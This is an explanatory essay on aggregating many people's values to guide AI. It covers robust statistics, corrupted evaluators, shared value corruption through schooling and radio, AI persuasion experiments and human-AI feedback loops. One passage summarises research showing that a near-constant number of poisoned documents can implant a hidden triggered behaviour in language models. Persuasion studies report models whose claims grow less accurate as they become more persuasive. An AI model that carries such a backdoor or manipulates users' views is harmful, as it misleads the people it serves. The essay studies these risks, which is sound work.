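Both sides are guessing, since nobody has observed anyone's values after this kind of reflection, but their guesses imply different benefits from aggregation. Habryka was at least 90% confident that Putin's extrapolated values would be acceptable, which leaves a risk of up to 10% that aggregation could reduce. The May reply's guess was that between 5% and 50% of all people would still want others to suffer as an end in itself, and that such people are over-represented in power. A commenter estimated that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and put the risk from a typical ruler at about 10%.

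Under Condorcet's assumptions, a majority vote of 101 people would remove nearly all the risk posed by a randomly chosen controller, as long as no more than 40% of people had dangerous values. If 50% did, the majority would be no safer than a random individual, and aggregation would help only to the extent that powerful people are worse than the public. The most pessimistic guesses about human nature therefore weaken the case for consulting everyone. According to the May reply, a group would still be safer, because people who care about others might choose well for everybody and the indifferent might not mind.

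The value of removing a small risk also depends on how bad the worst outcome would be. One of Habryka's critics would prefer no future at all to a new paradise in which one person suffers the longest torture physically possible. For someone with that view, even Habryka's 3% is alarming. If an AI system follows its controller's present wishes, reflection removes none of the corruption, so aggregation is more useful than one would infer from any of these figures.

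Habryka still favours broad representation, partly because he would rather have his own values included than leave everything to Putin's, but more because he wants to avoid arms races. If the future goes to whoever moves fastest, people have a reason to endanger everyone else to win it. He considers whether it might be right to commit in advance to destroying everything rather than let the most reckless competitor take control. That threat would apply only to people who had made catastrophe more likely by seizing power.

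## How far a corrupted minority can move different averaging rules

When corruption pushes some members of a large group in the same direction, their errors don't cancel, and how far they move the target depends on the aggregation rule. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1960s in the field of robust statistics, usually for faulty measurements rather than faulty values.

### When answers have no limit

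If people can name any number they like, such as a sum to spend on flood defences, one person can move the mean any distance. If 999 people answer £50 million, the last person can raise the mean to £1 billion by asking for about £950 billion.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. It stays at £50 million here, and asking for £950 billion affects it no more than asking for £51 million. The statistician Francis Galton recommended the median for group decisions in *One Vote, One Value* (1907). *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of a biography of Galton, quotes his complaint that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". The chapter also defends the median as democratic, because a majority of voters would think any other figure too high or too low.

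A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. It drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest, so it also discards the answers of honest people with unusual views. Trimming 10% from each end of 1,000 answers removes the 100 highest and the 100 lowest.

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest fraction of bad inputs that can push the result arbitrarily far. For 1,000 people, it is one in 1,000 for the mean, just over 10% for the 10% trimmed mean, and 50% for the median. The mean's breakdown point is effectively zero in large groups. Loh (2023) notes in the lecture slides *Robust statistics* that no rule has a higher breakdown point than the median if it meets one mild condition: when everyone's answer rises by the same amount, the result also rises by that amount.

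A rule can give a badly wrong result long before it breaks down, so statisticians also measure influence, the rate at which the result moves as bad answers replace a small share of the honest ones. Peter Huber compared influence to the effect of a tiny disturbance on a bridge, and the breakdown point to how large a disturbance has to be before the bridge collapses.

### A corrupted fifth of 1,000 people

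On the river scale, where answers run from 0 to 100, nobody can ask for £950 billion. Suppose that 800 people have honest views spread evenly along the scale, and that corruption has brought the other 200 to answer 100. The mean is

(800 × 50 + 200 × 100) / 1,000 = 60

The median is higher, at 62.5. There are 8 honest people for every point on the scale, so 500 of the 800 honest people answer below 62.5, and the other 300 and the 200 corrupted people make up the top half.

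The median does worse here because its shift depends on how many honest people it has to pass. Without the corrupted group, it would have 400 honest people on each side. Adding 200 people at the top moves the middle position up by 100 places, so the median has to pass 100 honest people. At 8 people per point, that is a shift of 12.5 points. The mean's shift depends instead on how far the corrupted answers are from the honest average, which is never more than 50 points on this scale.

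The formulas for influence lead to the same explanation. An answer x has influence x − μ on the mean, where μ is the honest average. An answer above the median m has influence 1/(2f(m)) on the median, where f(m) is the density of honest opinion at m. If honest views are spread evenly over 100 points, f(m) is 0.01, so an answer of 100 has an influence of 50 on either rule. Very small corrupted groups therefore do about equal damage to both. If a corrupted share ε all answer 100, the mean moves by 50ε points and the median by 50ε/(1 − ε), so the median moves further than the mean, and the gap widens as ε grows.

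The comparison changes with the honest views and the corrupted answers. Each row below has 800 honest people and 200 corrupted ones.

| Honest views | Corrupted answers | Mean | 10% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | All 100 | 60 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | All 70 | 54 | 55 | 62.5 |
| Bell curve around 50, standard deviation 15 | All 100 | 60 | 59.3 | 54.8 |
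| Half at 20, half at 80 | All 100 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 100 | All 1,000,000, with no upper limit | 200,040 | 125,049 | 62.5 |

In the last row, the median stays at 62.5, and it would stay there however extreme the corrupted answers became. The 10% trimmed mean fails because it discards only the top 100 answers, which leaves 100 of the 200 corrupted ones in the average. Trimming 20% at each end would remove every corrupted answer but also the 200 lowest honest ones, and the remaining 600 would again average 62.5.

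The second row shows that a group that corruption has moved to 70 shifts the median as far as a group at 100, because the median depends only on which side of it people fall. The median therefore protects well against a few extreme answers but poorly against many people who have drifted moderately in the same direction.

The median works best when most honest people are near the centre, as in the third row, because moving it past 100 of them shifts it by only about five points. It works worst when honest people fall into two camps. In the fourth row, a single corrupted person could move the median from the gap between the camps to 80.

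A high breakdown point is also less reassuring on a limited scale, where no rule can move arbitrarily far. If 499 of the 1,000 people answered 100 and the other 501 were spread evenly, the median would not have broken down by the usual definition, but it would be above 99. The mean would be about 75. Loh shows that the median has the smallest worst-case error when honest views are symmetrical around a single peak and bad answers can be anything at all. Those conditions suit faulty instruments better than a divided public answering on a fixed scale. (The median has a separate advantage when people lie about their values, because exaggerating gains them nothing.)

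### Why recruiting more people does not help

In 1964 Huber proposed a simple model of contaminated data, in which the answers follow the distribution

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εH

Here F₀ is the distribution of honest answers, ε is the contaminated share, and H is the distribution of bad answers, which can take any form. In the river example, ε is 0.2, F₀ is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and H is entirely at 100.

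Suppose an AI developer recruits people at random from a large population like this. As with any shared bias, recruiting more people brings the mean closer to the wrong answer, which here is 60. The median likewise converges to 62.5, the value b at which (1 − ε)F₀(b) = ½. Recruiting more people therefore doesn't remove the errors of 10 and 12.5 points.

The dilution argument would hold if the number of corrupted people stayed at 200 while the group grew. Among a million people, 200 answers of 100 would raise the mean by only 0.01 points. But if flattery corrupts one person in five, a million people will include about 200,000 corrupted ones, so enlarging the group doesn't dilute their influence.

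No rule can remove this error using the answers alone. Suppose honest answers follow the bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and the pooled answers are symmetrical around 50. The same pool could come from honest people centred on 45.2 with a corrupted fifth pulling upwards, or from honest people centred on 54.8 with a corrupted fifth pulling downwards. A rule that uses only the pooled answers must give the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong by at least 4.8 points in at least one of them. The median is 50, so its error is 4.8 in either case. Loh uses this argument to establish that no rule has a smaller worst-case error under these conditions.

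Removing suspicious answers before averaging doesn't solve the problem either. Loh warns that outliers are hard to recognise without a reliable estimate of the centre, and that several outliers can hide one another. Extreme answers about values can also be sincere, as they are for some of the honest people in the river example who answer 99 or 100. To exclude the corrupted group, a developer would need to know how people came by their views.

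### Limiting each person's influence

Engineers who train one model on many machines have a similar problem. Each machine computes an update to the model from its own share of the data, and a central server averages the updates. A machine that is broken or under an attacker's control can send anything. Computer scientists call such a machine Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who have to agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. A common defence is for the server to take a median or trimmed mean of the updates, on the assumption that only a limited fraction of the machines are Byzantine. This is easier with machines than with people, because honest machines working on similar data send similar updates, which makes an extreme one easy to spot, whereas honest people can disagree about almost anything.

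An honest majority may also be spread too thinly to help. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) considers people who rate a huge number of items, such as online videos, but each have time for only a few. Some items will have no honest ratings. If one malicious person rates such an item, that rating is both its mean and its median.

Their remedy is to cap what any one person can do. Under a rule with cap L, removing one person's ratings changes the score of each item by at most L, so F malicious people can move a score by at most F × L. Neither the mean nor the median has such a cap. Allouah and colleagues build one by modifying the median. They choose the score z that minimises

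z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θₙ|

where θₙ is person n's rating and both z and θₙ are distances from a default value. Without the first term, the result would be the ordinary median. With it, the score stays near the default until enough people pull it away.

Suppose the default is 50 and L is one point. A single malicious rater can move an unrated item only to 51. But ten honest people who think the item deserves 90 can move it only to 60, and reaching 90 takes 40 of them. A smaller L gives more protection but requires proportionally more honest participants. Whoever sets the default also has a good deal of influence over items that few people rate.

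The full method, Mehestan, first puts people's ratings on a common scale, because some raters are harsh and others generous. Allouah and colleagues tested it on artificial data with 150 voters and 300 items, where each honest voter rated about 8% of the items and each malicious voter rated them all. The version with a cap recovered the true scores better than the version without one when there were malicious voters, and only slightly worse when there were none. However, all the honest voters had the same underlying preferences and differed only in how they used the scale. The test shows that a cap can protect an existing consensus from attackers, which is easier than finding a fair target among people who disagree. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no rule with such a cap can always recover preferences that only a majority share.

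A cap does little to limit the influence of a corrupted fifth of the population. In the river example, where 1,000 people rate the same item, L = 1 would reduce the result only from 62.5 to 61.8. The bound F × L grows with the number of corrupted people, so a developer who recruited more people would have to lower L to keep the same guarantee.

### Models trained on many people's contributions

Preference training limits each evaluator's influence, because an evaluator can mark one output as better than another but not as a million times better. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under the ideal conditions of unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every output, the reward model would rank outputs by the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers them to a randomly chosen alternative. Each evaluator would then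 have a small and limited effect on the ranking.

A corrupted fifth of evaluators can still do considerable damage. If they always choose the worse of two outputs, the better one ranks higher only when more than 62.5% of honest evaluators prefer it, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Training can then magnify the mistake. Halpern and colleagues point out that when developers push a model strongly towards high scores, even a small difference in score can greatly change how often it produces each output. In practice the comparisons are also sparse, so the reward model has to extend a few evaluators' judgments to many situations that nobody has judged.

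Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) that the number of malicious documents needed to implant a behaviour in a language model stayed nearly constant as the training data grew. The behaviour was simple and appeared only in particular circumstances, and Anthropic was unsure whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

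This matters for the dilution argument because a trained model can learn different behaviour for different circumstances instead of averaging all its training data. If only a few documents deal with some circumstance, millions of documents about other things may do nothing to counteract them. Similarly, if only malicious people have rated an item, ratings of other items may not correct theirs. A tiny share of the data therefore doesn't guarantee a tiny influence on every question, even when the number of bad contributors is fixed and averaging would have made their influence negligible.

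The implanted behaviour had little or no honest material to compete with, and the models otherwise behaved normally, so the finding does not show that a few people can change a model's values on questions that many others have also addressed. The behaviour also came from deliberate attacks, whereas people with corrupted values who answer sincerely would not usually coordinate to teach a model one specific response. To get the protection of averaging, a developer could combine people's answers to each question before training the model on the results, though questions that few people had answered would still be vulnerable.

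## Corruption shared through media, schooling and culture

A corrupted fifth of the population does so much damage because its members all err in the same direction. Such groups rarely form by coincidence, since people who grow up in the same country are taught the same lessons, hear the same broadcasts and copy one another. Whatever has distorted one person's values has therefore probably reached many others.

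### How many independent people a crowd is worth

In the river example, averaging shrank individual errors on the assumption that they were independent. Suppose instead that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Each error still has variance σ². The variance of the sum of n errors is now the n separate variances plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people:

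nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding people shrinks the term (1 − ρ)/n towards zero but leaves ρ as it was. The effective number of people is the number of independent people whose average would have the same variance. It is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which approaches 1/ρ as the group grows.

| People consulted | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
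|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| 1 million | 999 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 8 billion | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 5 |

If ρ = 0.05, averaging over all of humanity reduces error only about as much as averaging over 20 independent people. This is a weak correlation, since one person's error would explain only 0.25% of the variance in another's. But if σ is 20 points on the river scale, the typical error of the average cannot fall below about 4.5 points. With a thousand independent people, it would be about 0.6 points.

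A correlation like this could come from an event that affects everyone a little and might have pushed them either way, such as a war or a run of bad harvests. A push in one predictable direction, the c of the error model, is worse, because averaging removes none of it. The average squared error of the result is

c² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With c = 10, σ = 20 and ρ = 0.05, one person's answer is typically wrong by about 22 points, and the average of eight billion people's answers by about 11. Most of the remaining error comes from c.

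Nobody has measured ρ or c for value corruption in general, because that would require knowing what everyone's uncorrupted values are. Researchers have instead looked for cases where an influence reached some people but not others who were otherwise similar.

### What schools can do

Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used a national survey from 1996 and 2006 that asked Germans seven questions about Jews. They had answers from about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, all with German parents and grandparents. They counted a respondent as a committed anti-Semite for giving one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions, one of which was whether Jews have too much influence in the world.

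About 10% of people born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, met this standard, compared with 3.6% of everyone else. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth estimated the difference at 5.8 percentage points. Half a century after the regime fell, the cohort's average answer to the seven questions was also 0.35 points more hostile, equivalent to about 6 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

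The effect was largest where prejudice was already common. Growing up under the Nazis raised the share of committed anti-Semites by about 5 percentage points in places where anti-Semitic parties had won no votes before the First World War, and by about 3 points more for every 10 points of pre-war support for those parties. The local number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members made no detectable difference, so Voigtländer and Voth inferred by elimination that schools and youth organisations, which reached children everywhere, probably caused most of the effect. The same children also lived through bombing and defeat, and comparing birth years can't fully separate the effects of those experiences from the effects of what they were taught.

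A Chinese reform allows a cleaner comparison. Between 2004 and 2010, the government introduced a new high-school politics curriculum that it openly intended to shape pupils' beliefs. Provinces switched in different years, and only for pupils starting high school, so pupils one year apart in the same province could study different textbooks. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and compared the change in attitudes between successive year groups in provinces that had switched with the change between the same year groups in provinces that had not. This removes fixed differences between provinces and nationwide trends.

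Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought China more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets and of democracy without limits. On these subjects, attitudes moved by around 10–20% of a standard deviation in the direction the government wanted. Trust in banks, foreign investors and people in general did not change, so the new books had not simply made students more trusting. Cantoni and colleagues estimated what share of the students who would otherwise have rejected an intended view came to accept it. The median share across the questions was 8%, and it exceeded 20% for more than a quarter of them.

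The government did not get everything it wanted. Attitudes to environmental protection moved slightly in the opposite direction from the one it intended, and the effects on national identity were too small to distinguish from chance. The students were also an academic elite, so they may have learned their textbooks unusually well or been unusually hard to persuade.

A shift of 10–20% of a standard deviation would be hard to notice in any one student, because many stronger influences also shape that student's views. Averaging leaves this shared shift intact but reduces independent errors to 20% of a standard deviation with 25 people and 10% with 100, so in any larger group the textbook would affect the average more than all the individual errors combined.

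Not every shared influence is corruption. Hatred that children learned from false claims about Jews is clearly corruption, because they would probably reject it once they knew the facts and how they had learned it. Greater trust in officials is harder to classify, because on reflection some of the students might resent the textbook, while others might think it had taught them something true.

### Regimes and radio

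The division of Germany exposed whole populations to different systems for over forty years. In *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that after reunification East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, especially if they had lived under communism for many years. The gap was narrowing, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln expected it to close within one or two generations.

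Later survey data suggest this was optimistic. In 1997, people from the East were about 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to want the state to provide financial security for groups such as the old and the sick. By 2017, the gaps had narrowed by only 4 to 12 points. After 2002, most of the narrowing came from young people replacing old ones rather than individuals changing their minds, and children born after reunification to East German parents still tended to favour state provision. At that pace, opinions about support for the sick would take roughly another century to converge.

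The two halves of Germany already differed somewhat before the division, and many people left the East before 1961, so the East German regime may not explain the whole gap. The comparison also can't show which side had the sounder values, because it measures only the difference between them and both systems may have shifted what people valued.

Radio can work much faster. During the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) estimated its effect by comparing each village's reception with the number of people there whom the authorities later prosecuted for violence. Reception depended largely on the hilly terrain between a village and the transmitters, which was close to random. An increase of one standard deviation in coverage was associated with 12–13% more participants. Coverage by another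 station, which did not call for genocide, had no such effect. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the total, to RTLM.

Many of those 51,000 may never have heard the station. About 16,000 of the additional militia members joined because neighbouring villages had reception, and about 6,000 because their own did. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the station won over a few influential local people, who then recruited others face to face. So an AI developer could not protect a survey from a corrupting broadcast just by leaving out the people who heard it.

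One critic has objected that being able to receive a station is a poor guide to who listened to it. The figures also measure conduct rather than values. RTLM made it clear that the government would not punish killers and that Tutsi property could be taken, so some listeners may have joined in because they expected to profit, without any change in their values.

### When people hear one another's answers

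People can also come to hold similar views without any teacher or broadcaster. This matters for organised public input because participants usually discuss a question before they answer it.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 people factual questions and let them revise their estimates over several rounds. Some saw other participants' answers or the average answer, while a control group saw neither. Among those who saw this information, estimates became more similar and confidence rose, but the collective estimate did not improve. As the range of answers narrowed, the truth was more likely to lie near its edge, so an observer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been misled.

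This result was controversial. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) called it surprising because earlier research had found that groups became more accurate when members received statistics or arguments from the previous round. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported that exchanging estimates improved the group's average when everyone had equal influence. People with accurate first estimates tended to revise them less, so the others moved towards the truth.

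Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants to explain the disagreement. They modelled a group's final estimate as

ωa₁ + (1 − ω)ā

where a₁ is the first estimate of one especially influential person, ā is the average first estimate and ω is that person's extra influence. If the first estimates are independent, the variance of this result in a large group approaches ω²σ². When ω is one third, a crowd of any size is therefore worth at most nine independent people.

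In the experiments, equal influence worked better when the first estimates followed a bell curve. When a few people had guessed far too high, as often happens when people estimate large numbers, concentrated influence worked better, because the influential person was unlikely to be one of them.

Almaatouq and colleagues studied only questions with a correct numerical answer. Becker and colleagues' explanation requires the people nearest the truth to be the hardest to sway, and nothing guarantees this for values. Dai, writing about manipulation, worried that the people hardest to sway would be those who think their values are simple and settled. If so, discussion might pull a group towards its most certain members instead of its least corrupted ones.

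Discussion is also a poor remedy for a bias the group already has. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, people who learn one another's estimates usually move towards the most common values, so a biased crowd clusters more tightly around the wrong answer. A developer could collect private answers before discussion and compare them with the answers people give afterwards. This would show what the discussion changed, but not what people had absorbed beforehand.

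### Status as a common cause

A ministry wrote the Chinese textbooks, and a small group of extremists ran RTLM. Dai has proposed a source of shared corruption that nobody has to direct. In *Morality is Scary* (2021), he raised the possibility that moral beliefs are largely products of competition for status. In his view, very few people try to work out what is right by careful reasoning, and most adopt whatever values raise their standing in their own group.

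The psychologist Jonathan Haidt suggests that moral reasoning is a skill humans evolved to justify their own actions and defend the teams they belong to (quoted in Seliger, *Is most narrative art just a series of status games?*).

In a hypothetical village where people admire whoever condemns waste most fiercely, each speaker gains by being a little stricter than the last, and children grow up taking the result for plain morality. A survey of the villagers' values would then measure the outcome of this competition to be strictest. If every society has competitions like this, the values all humans share may be corrupted too, in which case consulting everyone would only measure the corruption more precisely.

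One reader who argued with Dai about status and philosophy complained that he and others rarely define status, so it can explain any behaviour after the fact. The complaint is reasonable, because if people who follow their group are seeking status, and people who defy it are seeking status from somebody else, no observation could count against the theory.

The other critic doubted Dai's preferred alternative of careful philosophical reasoning, arguing that academic philosophers often have worse judgment than ordinary people. The critic attributed this partly to who enters each field, as with philosophers of religion, most of whom believe in God. This doesn't show that the public's values are sound, but it weakens the case for replacing the public with a reflective few, as does the fact that philosophers also compete for status.

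Another difficulty is that people might keep a belief even after learning that it had an unflattering origin. A woman who learned that she first opposed slavery because her friends admired abolitionists might be embarrassed, but she would probably still oppose it. Status competition would count as corruption only if people would reject many of their values once they understood where those values came from. Neither Dai nor his critics have shown how many they would reject.

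### Drawing people from many cultures

The obvious defence against shared corruption is to consult people who have not shared it. Suppose a developer recruits equal and very large numbers from K cultures. Two people from the same culture have errors with correlation ρ, and two people from different cultures have errors with a lower correlation, ρ₀. The variance of the average is then approximately

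σ²(ρ₀ + (ρ − ρ₀)/K)

If ρ is 0.05 and errors are independent across cultures (ρ₀ = 0), a sample from 50 cultures is equivalent to 1,000 independent people, compared with 20 for a sample from a single culture. But if ρ₀ is only 0.01, the same sample is equivalent to about 93 independent people, and adding more cultures cannot raise this above 100.

Mixing generations and countries also dilutes a bias limited to one group. People born in the 1930s made up about 17% of Voigtländer and Voth's sample, so their extra hostility of 0.35 points raised the average for all Germans by only about 0.06. In a sample drawn equally from 50 countries, it would raise the average by about 0.001.

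The result of averaging is less certain when several cultures have each been influenced separately. Averaging the values of East and West Germans gives a point between what the two regimes taught. That point is free of corruption only if the regimes pushed values in opposite directions by equal amounts, and there is no general reason to expect that.

The defence fails if the source of corruption reaches every culture, as a worldwide broadcaster or an AI system with users in every country would, or if the source is human nature. Voigtländer and Voth cite studies from several countries in which children favoured their own group and disliked outsiders before they had started school. If that tendency distorts adult values, sampling more cultures will not remove it, though the biases may partly cancel because different cultures dislike different outsiders. They will not cancel where the outsiders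 are the same everywhere, as with animals or people not yet born.

An influence that reached everyone would also be very hard to detect. The German, Chinese and Rwandan studies could measure an influence because it had not reached some people, who served as the comparison group. Without such a group, the influence's effect would look like ordinary human opinion.

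## Persuasion by AI systems that talk to whole populations

A chatbot that much of humanity consults could be an influence of this kind, leaving few unaffected people for comparison. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that 1.2 billion people, about one in seven worldwide, were using its chatbot ChatGPT every week, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a Russian news report.

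People have always taken advice, but their advisers used to differ. If a thousand people each ask a different friend how much water farms should get, the friends' quirks will partly cancel. If they all ask the same AI model, the advice comes from the same set of dispositions, because the developer trains the model once and runs identical copies of it in every conversation. The replies vary with the question and the user, but a slight lean towards farmers will show up in most conversations about rivers. In the error model, this lean is part of c, the shared push that averaging does not remove. If it moves every user by two points, it moves the average of all humanity by about 0.3 points, but if the developer recruits evaluators from its own users, their average moves by the full two points.

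### How far one conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people almost 12 points more than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in one experiment still showed 36% to 42% of the immediate effect.

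Tailoring a model's case to each listener need not make AI persuasion less correlated than broadcasting, because it changes the argument and not the conclusion. Tailoring also seems to add little persuasive effect. Giving the models information about the user, such as their initial opinion, age or party, increased the effect by only 0.43 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A persuader can therefore give everybody much the same case with almost no loss of effect.

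Models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. They moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The team also trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9. Dai had expected manipulation to be easy to train because developers can test whether it has worked. The experiment supports this for stated opinions, though not necessarily for deeper values.

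*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. Ordinary members of the public moved their partners' opinions by 4.7 points, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved them by 8.3. The AI systems moved them by about 13. Debaters who returned for eight hours of coaching, with access to the AI that had beaten them, still moved opinions by about 4 points less than it did.

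The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the experimenters limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were also poor at noticing errors, since the share of false claims they heard barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up.

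Elections are a harder test, because many voters already have firm views about the candidates. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), covers the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, among other votes. Participants talked with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. *AI can change political opinions*, by Petrova (2025), reports that about six minutes of conversation in the American experiment could move people by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. This is more than political advertising usually achieves. About a third of the effect remained after more than a month. However, Nature Asia points out that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign might differ.

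All these experiments show what a model can do when it is instructed to persuade. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, and the bias it acquires by accident probably influences people less than a deliberate campaign would.

### Influence without an argument

Experiments on writing assistants are closer to everyday use, because participants don't set out to hear an argument. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one answer. They were about twice as likely to argue for that answer, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had shifted the same way. Most did not notice that the assistant was biased.

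Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025), in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, found the same pattern when people wrote about other public questions, including the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions. Biased suggestions had a stronger effect than a fixed text. The experimenters warned some participants about the bias beforehand and others afterwards, but Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". This suggests that developers may not be able to protect a later survey of people's values just by telling them about a model's lean.

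*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People writing with an assistant tend to evaluate and build on its ideas instead of searching their memory for ideas, as people do when they write alone. Even if they reject a suggestion, the assistant has determined which idea they considered.

The experimenters biased these assistants on purpose, so the results show how people respond to bias but don't measure the strength or direction of bias in the products people actually use.

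### When the AI learns from people it has influenced

An AI influences the public it talks to. If its developer practises aggregation, the public also influences the AI, because each new version of the model learns from people who have been talking to the previous one.

A simple model shows why this matters. Let xᵢ be person i's answer on the river scale, x̄ the average answer and a the AI's own position. In each round, the developer sets the AI to the average, but the training adds a small constant bias b:

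a = x̄ + b

Each person then moves a fraction α of the way towards the AI:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + α(a − xᵢ)

Averaging the second equation over everybody gives

new x̄ = x̄ + αb

Suppose α is 0.05 and b is 2 points. The average rises by 0.1 points every round, or 10 points in a hundred rounds, and under these equations it keeps rising until it reaches the end of the scale. If the developer had fixed the AI permanently at 52, the average could never have passed 52. Consulting people again each round removes this limit, because each version starts from an average that the previous version raised. The result doesn't depend on the number of people, so a larger group drifts just as fast.

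People also become more alike. Each round multiplies every person's distance from the average by 1 − α, and the variance by (1 − α)². After ten rounds, about 36% of the original variance is left. A procedure that treats agreement as a sign of sound values would therefore assign higher confidence to the target as the target got worse.

The drift depends on the bias keeping the same direction. If each new version were biased by two points in a new random direction, the average would typically be only about one point from where it started after a hundred rounds. A bias with a lasting cause, such as a flaw in the training method, is therefore far more harmful than an equally large one that changes with every release.

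*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how an AI can make its users overconfident even when no bias is assumed. In the model, the AI and its users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes noisy measurements and reports a belief to the AI, which combines the reports and sends the result back. Users treat this result as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own reports. They therefore count their own evidence twice and become too confident, and the AI then learns from their overconfident reports.

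Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each user's reported confidence and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's. Confidence that travels from the users to the AI and back returns multiplied by

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this number is below 1, beliefs converge on the truth. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a constant rate, so new evidence soon has almost no effect and everyone settles on a wrong value. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push the number above 1. With a billion users, much smaller weights would seem to be enough, but Qiu and colleagues note that people may give less weight per person to a report about a larger group.

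In the drift model the average keeps moving, whereas in the Lock-in model it gets stuck wherever early errors left it. The Lock-in model is also about facts, so there is a correct answer that the average can miss. For values, the nearest equivalent to a correct answer is what people would have concluded on informed reflection.

The evidence for such loops outside mathematics is mixed. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed about 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed, and their own judgments became more biased. This supports the assumption that people shift towards the AI's judgments, though judging faces is very different from judging right and wrong.

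Qiu and colleagues also used a small language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an authority that knew only what they believed. On all four topics tested, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, their beliefs ended up bunched near one extreme. Simulated people may be more compliant than real people, so the simulation demonstrates the effect but doesn't predict how real people would behave.

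Qiu and colleagues took their data on real use from WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. It turned downward at the three dates when a new version replaced an old one, although not on every measure. Among the most active users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. People might also have started using the chatbot for different tasks, which would change the concepts in their messages without changing their values.

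Developers could measure a model's effect on users' values much better, because they already give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. Surveying the groups some months later and comparing their values would show whether a version had shifted them, at least before the change spread between the groups through conversation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

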